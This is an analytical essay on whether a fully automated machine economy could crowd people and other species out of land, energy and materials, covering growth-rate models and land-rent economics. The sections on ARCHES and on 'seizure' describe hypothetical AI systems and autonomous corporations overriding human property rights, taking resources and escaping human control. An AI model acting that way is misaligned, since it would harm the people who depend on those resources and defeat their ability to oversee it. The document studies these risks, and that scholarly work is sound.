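# Would large-scale automated production crowd out people and other species? The resource-competition argument

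## The claim that machine production would crowd out people and other species

The resource-competition argument starts from an economy in which machines can do nearly all productive work, including making and repairing more machines. Such an economy, called automated production here, could keep growing without hiring anyone, but it would still compete with people, crops and wild species for resources such as electricity, metals and land. According to the argument, if it grew large enough, people could no longer feed and house themselves, and other species would lose their habitats.

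Economists, roboticists and AI safety researchers have each contributed to this argument. It differs from the better-known worry about jobs because a person with a good income could still lose out if land and energy became expensive enough. It also differs from the better-known worry about hostile AI because ordinary firms could in principle crowd out people and other species by buying ordinary inputs.

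### Rival resources, rents, stocks and flows

Machines and living things can compete only over rival resources, meaning things that one user cannot use without denying them to another. A parking space is rival because it holds only one car at a time. Software is not rival because, like a recipe, any number of people can use it at once. However, the computer that runs the software is rival, as are the electricity the computer draws and the site it occupies.

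Some rival resources are also fixed factors, inputs that investment cannot increase. A seaside town can add hotel rooms but not much beach, so when more visitors come, it gets taller hotels and more expensive beachfront. The beachfront's owners collect a scarcity rent, which is income above the cost of supplying something, earned because it is scarce. A car park beside a stadium costs about the same to run on match day as on a quiet day, but the owner can charge five times as much, and most of the difference is scarcity rent. Households and pension funds own land too, so machine demand for land would enrich some people while pricing out others.

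A stock is a quantity at a moment, like a bank balance, and a flow is a quantity per unit of time, like a salary. Sunlight on a field is a flow, and using this year's light takes nothing from next year's. A copper deposit is a stock, and so is the copper already in wires and motors. A solar farm therefore displaces a crop only while it stands. A gas turbine burns fuel that nobody can use again, and a motor holds copper that a recycler may later recover. Combining these uses into one figure for "resource use" hides the differences between them, which are most of what matters for the argument.

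### Five premises

The full conclusion follows only if all five of the statements below are true, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Automated production can grow without human labour. Factories that make most of their own parts, with few staff anywhere in the supply chain (mines and power stations included), would support this. A single essential task that only people could do would tie growth to the human population again. How fast such growth could run is a further question.

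2. Its growth needs rival resources. In one sense this is trivial, because every machine has mass and draws power. What is open is how much the need grows as output grows. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, points out that GDP could keep rising through such things as online trade with no increase in energy or materials. Records of electricity, metal and land use per unit of output bear on this directly.

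3. Those resources cannot expand as fast as demand. The evidence here is about rates: the years it takes to open a mine or build a power line, set against the time in which demand doubles. An absolute ceiling is not necessary, since a long enough lag would also produce a shortage, though one that ends. Cheap substitutes, good recycling or supply from space would count against the premise.

4. Machine uses win the resources from living users. Somebody or something has to transfer the actual hectare or megawatt. Farmland sales to industrial developers would be evidence for it, as would households losing supply to larger customers. Zoning rules, water rights and nature reserves that hold up against rich bidders would be evidence against, and so would machine owners who prefer to build in deserts.

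5. The losses are severe. This is a matter of calories, clean water, shelter, habitat and surviving populations. A rise in the price of land does not establish it.

If one premise fails, the others may still hold. For instance, production might grow enormously but get its energy from sunlight on land that nobody farms and few species inhabit.

### From Butler to ARCHES

The English writer Samuel Butler discussed the reproduction of machines in his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which appeared in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. He signed it Cellarius, but a later article in the same newspaper, held in the Papers Past archive, identifies him as the writer. Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and that people would become to them what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat people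 well rather than let them starve, because machines would depend on people to feed them, mend them and help them breed. This dependence would last "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", which he thought was a remote prospect, although he noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. The letter contains no argument about scarce land or fuel. Its lasting contribution is the idea behind the first premise, that people have power over machines for as long as machines cannot reproduce without them.

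In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. His prediction concerns intellect and control and does not involve prices or raw materials.

*Replicating Systems Concepts* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a NASA summer study of a self-replicating factory on the Moon. The chapter opens with the rising cost of fossil fuel and the gradual depletion of rich, accessible ores. Scarcity on Earth is thus part of the background to building such a factory, whereas later writers treat scarcity as something such factories might cause.

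Later writers usually credit the roboticist Hans Moravec with the economic version of this claim, in which robotic industries compete for matter, energy and space and bid up their prices until people cannot pay. His essays of the early 1990s are more varied. In *The Age of Robots* (1993) he expected the prices of food and manufactured goods to plummet, but thought people without wages would be unable to buy even cheap goods. In what he called the ridiculous extreme, robots would fill warehouses with essentials that nobody could afford. He proposed that voters tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He also expected the companies to move to cheap sites that people dislike because they are too hot, dry, poisonous or remote.

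Nothing in Moravec's 1993 scenario drives land prices beyond human reach, because its companies earn most of their income from human customers. Human spending therefore limits what they can sell. The crowding-out argument works only if the machine economy is itself the main buyer, using its output to build more machines.

Moravec did describe such an economy, but in space. In a press profile that Elon University reproduces, he imagines a company going bankrupt and leaving its research division unsupervised, where it becomes "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Competing machines then convert all the local materials into more machines and use all the available sunlight. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he adds that as the open frontier shrinks, success comes to depend on making finer use of the matter and space already in hand. Such efficiency reduces the resources each task needs, but it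 gives an expanding population of machines no reason to leave any resources unused.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, combined the economic and biological arguments. They imagine autonomous corporations (firms that run without people) taking over finance, supply chains and manufacturing, then mining, oil drilling and forestry, until the corporations can sustain and expand an economy among themselves. People would then have nothing to offer in trade and "no power to bid for the continued preservation of the human species". Critch and Krueger cite Turing's talk for the claim that people could not stop such an economy, but they read a good deal into his remark, which was about control.

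Critch and Krueger argue that people can survive little change to their environment. Human bodies need oxygen, liquid water, air and water free of many poisons, complex digestible food, and temperature, pressure and radiation within narrow limits. Machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Critch and Krueger conclude that most possible future states of the Earth would kill people, and that an AI technology that unstoppably transformed the planet, without any effort to make it safe, would probably produce one of those states.

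The physical contrast is sound. The step from there to "probably" is weaker, because it rests on a comparison with a planet generated at random, and nobody would build or deploy machines at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they leave the size of the risk open. The contrast also implies, though they do not say so, that machines that tolerate heat, cold and poor air can work where few people want to live, as Moravec expected. This eases the competition for farmland and cities, but waste remains a danger because gases and heat released in a desert spread beyond it.

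### When a higher price becomes severe scarcity

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contains the most compact recent statement of the claim. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need human labour, and that AI could remove that need. In the extreme case, which the paper calls absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and rising prices for these make necessities unaffordable even while total output grows. The paper adds that if AI systems use the resources more efficiently than people do, this alone creates pressure to move the resources away from human uses. The passage is only a few sentences long, is worded conditionally, and gives no quantities or model of prices.

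Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with a milder case, relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of the economy shrinks. A price index alone cannot distinguish the two. Severe scarcity here means that people cannot obtain enough food, water, warmth or shelter with the income, property and public support they have. Suppose a household earns 1,000 a month and spends 400 on necessities. If those prices triple while its income quadruples, it pays 1,200 out of 4,000 and is better off. If prices stay the same but its income falls to 300, it can no longer afford those necessities. Part of a price rise may also be temporary, because higher prices prompt suppliers to produce more and buyers to switch to something else.

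The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that in an astronomically large economy, even a tiny share of income would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that this fails if food stays subject to environmental limits and to competition from other uses, because its price then rises with economic output. He cites the role of biofuels in recent famines as a precedent. Land shows why growth may not help. If people receive one per cent of all income, and every buyer spends the same fraction of income on renting land, people get the use of one per cent of the land however large the economy becomes, even though growth lets them afford much more computing.

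Real buyers want different things, and machine owners might spend a far smaller share of their income on fertile land than people do. The calculation also assumes that people have to rent. People who already own their land and decline to sell can stay on it as long as the law protects them and they can pay any taxes due.

### Markets, selection and seizure

Machine uses could win resources from living users in three quite different ways, which writers on the subject tend to run together.

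The most ordinary way to crowd others out is to pay more than they can. A developer offers more for a field than a farmer can, the owner sells, and nobody breaks a law. Economists can study this with models of wages and rents, and governments can respond with transfers, taxes and planning rules. Unlike poor people, wild species have no income and no title to the land, so their fate depends on whether people buy land for them or pass laws to protect them.

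Selection needs no buyer with a plan. Among firms or machines that reproduce, those that put more of their gains into expansion become more common, whatever their designers had in mind. Pueyo sets this out with an equation for the earnings that all firms together keep for growth:

RE = F(R, L, K) − wL − (i + δ)K − g

Here F is output made from natural resources R, labour L and capital K. Firms subtract wages w, payments i to the households that own the capital, depreciation δ (the wearing out of capital) and net taxes g. They can use what remains to expand, so firms that pay less to workers, shareholders and governments outgrow the others. Pueyo expects payments to shareholders to fall towards zero along with wages. If he is right, owning shares in robot companies would not protect people, and competition would also push down the taxes that fund Moravec's pensions. But he reaches this result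 by assuming almost no political constraint on markets and almost no technical limits. A state that could enforce its taxes on every firm would remove the advantage of not paying them. A related hypothesis, substrate-needs convergence, extends the selection argument to self-maintaining machinery that gradually reshapes its surroundings to meet its needs.

Seizure involves no exchange. Critch and Krueger compare it with a virus that takes cells apart for material to copy itself and kills the host as a side effect. The virus has no hostility towards the host and needs no general intelligence, only a way past the immune system. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe how an economy might reach the point of seizure. At first, people and autonomous AI systems accumulate capital side by side, and the AI respects human property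 while the human share shrinks. Because the planet is finite, the human and AI economies may then come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, unless the AI economy operates entirely in space, and a sufficiently capable AI may disregard human property rights.

This conflict does not follow from their model. Its production function contains physical capital, human cognitive work and AI, but no term for land, energy or ores. They also assume in their policy analysis that people avoid a takeover, and grant that redistribution would be irrelevant after one. Evidence about whether AI systems would seize resources has to come from how they behave when rules obstruct them and how well people can control them. Land and electricity prices would be a poor guide, because a system that can take a resource does not need to bid for it.

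## How fast production could grow once machines build machines

A bakery that buys a second oven needs someone to work it. Whole economies face the same limit, because investors can double the number of machines in a few years while the workforce grows slowly, and machines without workers stand idle. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. The shortage of labour explains why extra saving would bring so little extra growth. It is also part of the reason people save so little, though they also like to consume.

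The limit goes away if factories can make the workers too. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, expects this to follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a machine, and people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. He wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI, so his growth rates describe what would happen once AGI existed.

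### The von Neumann growth rate

Without a labour limit, growth depends on how quickly existing machines and buildings can produce another set like themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest possible rate, which an economy reaches when it reinvests all its output in copying its capital.

Suppose an economy has only one product, a machine that can make more machines. A workshop with 100 of them makes 100 more in a year. It uses up 40 as materials and parts, and needs another 10 to replace machines that wear out. The remaining 50 are new capacity, so the workshop grows by half. In general, the growth rate g is

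g = (1 − a)/b − δ

where a is the share of output that production uses up, b is the capital needed for one unit of annual output, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Here that gives (1 − 0.4)/1 − 0.1 = 0.5. Binder's rates assume continuous compounding, so the doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate. At 0.5 a year, output doubles in about 17 months.

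Real machine makers have suppliers, which must grow at the same pace. Suppose each unit of machines contains half a unit of steel. The factory needs one unit of machinery to make one unit of machines a year, and the steel mill needs two units of machinery to make one unit of steel a year. Making one unit of machines a year therefore takes two units of machinery, one in the factory and one in the mill. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, replacements use 0.2 of the new unit, and the remaining 0.8 enlarges the stock of 2 by 40 per cent. The same calculation without the steel mill would give growth of 90 per cent.

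An input-output table makes it possible to do this for hundreds of industries at once. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s to show what each industry buys from every other. The calculation needs three grids of numbers, or matrices. A holds the inputs that each industry uses up per dollar of output, B the equipment and buildings it needs per dollar of annual output, and D the capital it must replace each year. If x is the list of every industry's output and nobody consumes anything, then

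x = Ax + Dx + gBx

For most lists x, no value of g satisfies the equation, because some industries would outgrow their suppliers. Finding a list that works is an eigenvalue problem. For an interconnected economy, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees exactly one solution in which every industry has positive output. In that solution, g is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate that all the industries can sustain together, and x gives the mix of industries that achieves it.

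### Binder's estimate from US data

Binder made this calculation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which he revised in May 2026. He used the 2017 tables, kept the 398 sectors whose industry and commodity codes match, and assumed that machines did all the work using that year's methods. He also counted the roads, water systems and public power utilities that private industry relies on, which raised the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

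How fast production could grow depends heavily on how much of the time machines run. Binder used four benchmarks. At "current" utilisation, plants run as they do now. "Full production" means no machines are idle during existing shifts, and "emergency" means plants run around the clock, as in wartime, stopping only for maintenance and cooling. The last benchmark is 168 hours a week, with no stops. He expects robot factories to operate between the emergency level and that maximum.

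| Growth rate per year, adding one cost at a time | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Doubled mining and fossil fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

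Binder's robot has a $30,000 body and works nearly all the time, so it replaces about four full-time people. For the computing, he relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the processing power needed to match a human brain, which implies that one server could replace about 130 workers. That figure is very uncertain, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. In Binder's own table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. In his later article, Binder nevertheless claims that such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

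Binder doubles mining costs to account for poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels, although his separate estimates for a fully electric economy show slower growth. Construction delays matter because steel in a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. Binder assumes that materials wait an average of one month when used for equipment and six months when used for structures. Since materials arrive gradually during a build, a six-month average wait corresponds to a construction time of about a year.

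After these adjustments, the growth rate is between 0.59 and 0.95 a year, so output doubles in about 9 to 14 months. These figures still assume that people consume nothing beyond what production requires. When Binder applies a standard economic formula for dividing output between present consumption and future growth, the growth rate falls to between 0.32 and 0.57 a year, and output doubles in about 15 to 26 months. He offers these lower rates as an illustration, since nobody knows how much such a society would save.

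Production grows fastest when the mix of industries shifts toward heavy industry. Construction rises from about 5 per cent of output to 20 per cent, machinery rises from 1 per cent to 17 per cent, and the share of primary metals grows elevenfold. Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, so Pueyo's point that GDP can rise through online trade without extra materials does not apply here. As long as production methods stay fixed, each doubling of output with this mix requires twice as much steel, cement and electricity.

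Similar calculations for 18 OECD countries gave an average of 0.54, leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose data Binder distrusts. Germany was slowest at 0.39. The result is therefore not peculiar to the United States, but the calculations all use the same method, so comparing countries would not expose a fault in it. The US capital data cover only about 70 broad industry groups, so he had to assume that many detailed sectors had the same capital needs as their group. A more serious limitation for the resource-competition argument is that he counts only equipment and structures as capital. The equations leave out land, so they cannot show when it would run short.

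Binder says he wrote the appendices "with heavy AI assistance", using Anthropic's Claude models, and that they are less polished than the main text. The appendices show how the matrices were constructed and how the countries compare, so an independent check would need to start there.

He regards the estimate as conservative, because a robot economy would not keep methods that employers chose when labour was expensive. In the third part of the series he lets methods change, using only technology that exists or once existed, and his central range rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Firms would no longer need offices, and they would build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. They might also revive older methods. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which would be worthwhile when robots cost about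 8 per cent of a human wage.

This faster range is much less certain. It assumes regulatory approval takes no time, and Binder did not recalculate the effect of resource depletion for the new methods. Some of the figures for how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become are Claude's engineering estimates, not based on measurements.

### Getting there from today's economy

No country could grow at these rates as soon as AGI arrived, because present economies make too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder models the transition in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, using a simplified economy of 71 sectors. In his model, a planner steers investment towards the fastest-growing mix of sectors while keeping everyone's consumption at or above its present level.

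Production of machinery and metals doubles within months because these sectors start small. Utilities, which supply electricity, grow slowest because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. If people save half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, electricity supply doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. Growth stays fast even if people save less. With no construction delay, the first doubling takes 2.6 years if people save half of output, 3.8 years if they save 30 per cent, and under six years if they save 20 per cent.

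In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of GDP each year into a self-copying robot sector. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it still doubles in about twelve years, because exponential growth soon makes up for the smaller investment. Regulation that held back most of the investment would therefore delay the doubling by only a few years.

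The four-year figure, however, assumes a planner for simplicity. Real investors do not know which factories others are about to build, and they stop investing when they doubt that anyone will buy the output. The figure is closer to an estimate of how long a well-run wartime mobilisation might take than to a forecast for markets.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a longer path that begins before robots can replace manual workers. In the first stage, AI directs human labour by monitoring workers through phones and sensors, telling them what to do next, and reorganising their firms. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage would raise physical output to ten times today's level. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers by a threefold gain from better-run firms, double that as office staff move into manual jobs,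 and round the result down to ten. The estimate seems too high, because their evidence for the threefold gain compares top firms with average ones in the present economy, and some top firms owe their lead to a good location or strong prices that others could not copy.

In the second stage, autonomous factories build robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first starts from US manufacturers, which produce about half the value of their physical capital each year. This implies a doubling in two years, or about one if factories run day and night under better management. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so would pay for itself in five months. After allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly and the savings on human staff, they get a doubling time of about a year or less.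 At one point, though, they conclude that doubling would take "a few years".

This does not independently confirm Binder's result. The two estimates share much of their data, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the comparison of output with capital.

They go further than Binder by expecting growth to accelerate. In many industries, the cost of a product halves after some number of doublings in production, a pattern called an experience curve. They guess that the robot population would double one to five times before robots became half as expensive, at which point the growth rate would double. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble products. To estimate how fast growth could ultimately become, they look at how quickly animals with brains reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

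Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and this part is the roughest. Their calculation extends the experience curves across a billionfold increase in the number of robots. Under the most favourable assumption, the robot population ends up doubling in less than a second, which shows how little we can learn from the curves that far from the data. Moreover, rats reproduce using food that other organisms have already made, and they don't have to build mines or chip factories.

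### Why most economists expect much slower growth

Economists' forecasts are far lower. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by a total of at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.53 per cent once he allows for tasks that are hard to learn because they depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Binder objects that forecasts of this kind hold AI at its 2023 level for a decade.

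A broader survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, covered 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger 2026). The median respondent in every group expected US growth of about 2.5 per cent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 per cent chance. Even in that scenario, experts predicted growth of only around 4 per cent. However, the scenario has AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, while Binder's calculation requires machines to do practically all of them.

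The economists' case rests on the difference between automating many tasks and automating all of them. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks limited by the slowest ones, the weak links. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US output, so on this view unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2 per cent richer. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports the resulting estimates as output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026),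 a critique that itself predicts at least 30 per cent.

A formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps to locate the disagreement. It concerns AI research, but the algebra works equally well for factories. If machines do a share α of all tasks in unlimited quantity and L people do the rest, total output cannot exceed

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. It is below 1 when replacement is hard. Suppose people still have to do one task in 20. If nothing else can substitute for that task (σ = 0), output can reach 20 times its starting level. If σ is 0.5, it can reach 400 times. If people have to do half of all tasks, the limits are only 2 and 4 times the starting level, respectively.

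Binder also gets a figure of 20, by supposing that workers from every other job move into the one machines can't do. He adds that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by the time output had grown twentyfold. That is a guess, and retraining everyone for one specialised job would be slow. But the formula does show that growth could still be enormous if machines did all but a few tasks, so the dispute is mostly about how fast α rises. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites models that support each side, including one in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

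Some of the gap also comes from what each side measures. When machines make goods very cheap, those goods count for less in GDP, and services that people still provide, such as childcare, count for more. GDP could grow modestly while the tonnage of steel multiplied. Competition for land, energy and metals depends on the tonnage, so a forecast of low GDP growth does not rule out much more competition. The relevant weak links are in mining, construction, power supply and manufacturing. A shortage of human singers would not slow these industries, but a rule that a qualified person must inspect every weld might.

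### Who would permit it, and who would buy the output

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the process but doubts that it could stop it. If one state banned the robots, a neighbour would take the factories and the profits, and a country that held back would fall behind its rivals in industrial and military strength. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, a country that reinvested everything would within two years have twice the output of one that reinvested half. The incentive to keep up is real, but it can't be used to estimate how long mines and power lines would wait for permission. Delay slows growth sharply in his own model. In a version without the extra mining costs, raising the wait for structures from zero to two years cuts growth at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.49.

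His argument about diffusion, the time firms take to adopt a new technology, is stronger. Slow adoption would delay rapid growth without lowering its eventual rate, and a delay of a few years is small compared with the uncertainty about when, or whether, AGI will arrive.

Demand is a harder question for Binder. He estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, enough to absorb three doublings and part of a fourth. Further growth would require demand for much larger houses, huge computing projects, weapons, or more factories. Moravec's robot companies faced the same limit, since they earned most of their income from human customers. In Binder's fastest economy, nearly all output goes into further expansion, which makes sense only if the owners expect to use the capacity later or want the power it brings. Ordinary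 consumer demand probably could not justify this expansion for long, though military rivalry could.

Binder's calculation is good evidence that physical output could double every year or two once machines did nearly all the work, at least until land or other inputs ran short, but it provides almost no evidence about whether anyone will build such an economy. Vasco Grilo made this criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum when he reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. Binder nearly concedes the point when he writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

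The table shows how long the economy would take to reach each multiple of its starting size at Binder's adjusted rates, and at the 2.5 per cent a year that the survey respondents expected. The times at Binder's rates leave out the slow first years of the transition. Binder expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, so the last row is a calculation rather than a forecast.

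| Doublings | Multiple of today's output | Years at 0.95 a year | Years at 0.59 a year | Years at 0.32 a year (people consume part) | Years at 2.5 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 84 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 11 | 140 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.3 | 12 | 22 | 281 |

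## How machines could outbid people for land, energy and materials

Binder's equations leave out land, so his machines never have to bid for it, but in a real economy they would. Suppose a farmer rents a field for $300 a year, and the owner of the automated factory next door could earn an extra $5,000 a year by expanding onto it. When the lease ends, the landlord rents the field to the factory owner. The farmer then bids against other farmers for another field, which raises rents across the district, even on land the factory owner never tried to rent.

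Food prices also rise, because fewer fields grow wheat and the remaining farmers have to cover higher rents. The price of bread rises by less than farm rents, since most of the price of a loaf pays for milling, baking, transport and shops. If land accounts for 5 per cent of the price and rents go up 63-fold, the loaf costs about four times as much, at least until farmers find ways to use less land. But bakeries also need sites and electricity, which machine firms bid for too.

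The machines also do the same work as people, so an employer won't pay a person more than a machine would cost. People who live on wages therefore earn less while paying more for food and housing, and landlords collect higher rents.

Some of these increases would be temporary, because farmers can raise yields and utilities can build power stations. But the supply of land is fixed, so higher rents could last.

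### Barnett's model with fixed land

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, works through this with a standard equation for total output:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

L is labour, including any machines that can replace workers. K is other capital, such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the general level of productivity. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land would double output. But land is fixed, so doubling labour and capital raises output by less than double.

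In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. The hourly wage is therefore aY/L, and the rent on a hectare is cY/W. Each exponent is also that input's share of income, so if c is 0.1, landowners receive a tenth of output.

Suppose c is 0.1, and machines raise both labour and capital 100-fold. Output rises by a factor of 100^0.9, or about 63. Wages fall to 63 per cent of their old level, because 63 times the output is spread over 100 times the labour. Rent rises 63-fold, because the same land supports 63 times the output.

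Suppose the wage was $20 an hour and a hectare rented for $300 a year, so 15 hours of work covered the year's rent. The wage has now fallen to about $12.60 and the rent has risen to about $18,900, so covering the rent takes 1,500 hours, which is 100 times as long as before and most of a full-time year.

That factor of 100 doesn't depend on how important land is to production. Dividing the wage by the rent gives

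wage / rent = (a/c) × (W/L)

With land fixed, the ratio of wages to land rent falls in proportion to the growth in labour. If c were 0.05 instead of 0.1, wages would fall only to 79 per cent of their old level, but an hour's work would still rent only a hundredth as much land as before.

Whether people can still afford to eat depends on how much land a diet takes. If a fifth of a hectare feeds one person, paying for the land for a year's food takes 3 hours of work at the start and 300 hours after the hundredfold expansion, a heavy but bearable burden for a full-time worker. After a thousandfold expansion it would take 3,000 hours, more than a full-time job provides. In this model, severe scarcity begins somewhere between those two points, and sooner for anyone with children to feed.

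The ratio does not depend on productivity, A. If better technology makes every input ten times as productive, the wage in the hundredfold example rises to $126, over six times its original level, and the worker can buy far more clothes and computers. But rent also rises tenfold, to $189,000, so renting the hectare still takes 1,500 hours of work, and a worker who is rich by ordinary measures could still have less room.

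Better crop yields also help, by reducing the land needed for each meal. If yields tripled, the land for a year's food would cost 1,000 hours after the thousandfold expansion, instead of 3,000. This would not help wild species or people who wanted a garden.

In the model, every hectare suits wheat and server halls equally well. If machine owners preferred deserts, as Moravec expected, desert rents could rise sharply while farm rents rose much less. The hundredfold ratio applies to direct competition for the same hectares, so it overstates the pressure on farmland to the extent that machines can go elsewhere.

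### What Barnett's probabilities are about

Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in January 2025, Barnett guessed that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence, the level that keeps a person alive, within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These numbers are his judgement and were not calculated from the equation. He weighed the model against regulation, customers who prefer human staff, and a period in which people hesitate to trust AI with management.

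Barnett's 20-year and 100-year guesses also seem to concern different shortages. In the short run, he worries mainly about ordinary capital. Computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would require long planning and slow permits, so AI workers could multiply much faster than the equipment they need. Wages would then fall even with plenty of empty land. Land and energy become the limits only in his long run, so the resource-competition argument can rely much more on the 100-year guess than on the 20-year one.

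Between those periods he thinks wages could rise for many years, because AI researchers would improve technology faster than scarcity pulled wages down. He expects this to end because productivity can't grow forever. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That shows growth must stop at some point within 30,000 years, but it is little evidence about whether growth will stop in the next hundred.

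Before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth pushed wages below subsistence in farming economies, some people died, labour became scarcer, and wages recovered. If machines can do the same work, the supply of labour doesn't shrink when people can't feed themselves, so wages can keep falling to the cost of running a machine, which Barnett expects to be lower than the cost of keeping a person alive.

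### How easily producers can do without land

Barnett's equation implicitly assumes that the elasticity of substitution between land and the other inputs is exactly 1, which keeps land's share of income constant however scarce land becomes. The results differ greatly at other values. The table repeats the hundredfold expansion of labour and capital, again starting with a tenth of income going to landowners.

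| | Elasticity 2 (easy to replace land) | Elasticity 1 (Barnett's equation) | Elasticity 0.5 (hard to replace land) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with the start | 83 times | 63 times | 9.2 times |
| Wage, compared with the start | 91% | 63% | 0.8% |
| Land rent, compared with the start | 9.1 times | 63 times | 84 times |
| Land that an hour's wage rents | a tenth | a hundredth | a ten-thousandth |
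| Landowners' share of income | 1% | 10% | 92% |

When firms can easily replace land, they respond to higher rents by building upwards and packing machines closer together. Wages in the first column never fall below 90 per cent of their starting level, however many machines people build, but an hour's wage rents less and less land.

When land is hard to replace, output can't exceed ten times its starting level, and nearly all the income goes to landowners. This is the most dangerous case for workers, but also the one in which the machine economy stops growing soonest. A thousandfold expansion and crippling land rents can occur together only if the elasticity of substitution is near or above 1, or if advances in technology keep reducing the amount of land needed.

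History gives some guidance on the right value. According to Growiec and colleagues, Trammell and Patel (2025) find in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that natural resources' share of income is under 5 per cent and has stayed fairly flat. An elasticity of 1 would produce a flat share, but so would an elasticity below 1 if inventions such as better fertiliser kept raising the land's output enough to compensate. The elasticity may also fall as the easy ways to save resources run out. For example, a firm can save land by stacking servers twenty floors high, but not by stacking solar panels, because the top ones would shade the rest.

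### When investors stop adding machines

Barnett's equation shows what happens if people build a hundred times as many machines, but not whether anyone would want to. As more machines are added to the same land, each new one earns less, and at some point investors would rather spend their money on something else.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models investors who weigh the return on a new machine against the pleasure of consuming today. The model also includes an input in fixed supply, which the paper calls minerals or matter. Wages eventually settle at what a machine earns for the same job, which is just enough to cover wear and compensate the investor for waiting to consume. In the main simulations, wear is 10 per cent of the machine's price each year and the compensation for waiting is 4 per cent. If a machine that replaced one worker cost $30,000, the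 worker would therefore earn $4,200 a year.

With the same values but no fixed factor, the wage would stay at $15,000, because machines would keep earning high returns while the economy grew by 18 per cent a year. Both wages scale with the assumed price of the machine, so they only illustrate the effect of a fixed factor. More patient investors would build more machines and push the wage even lower.

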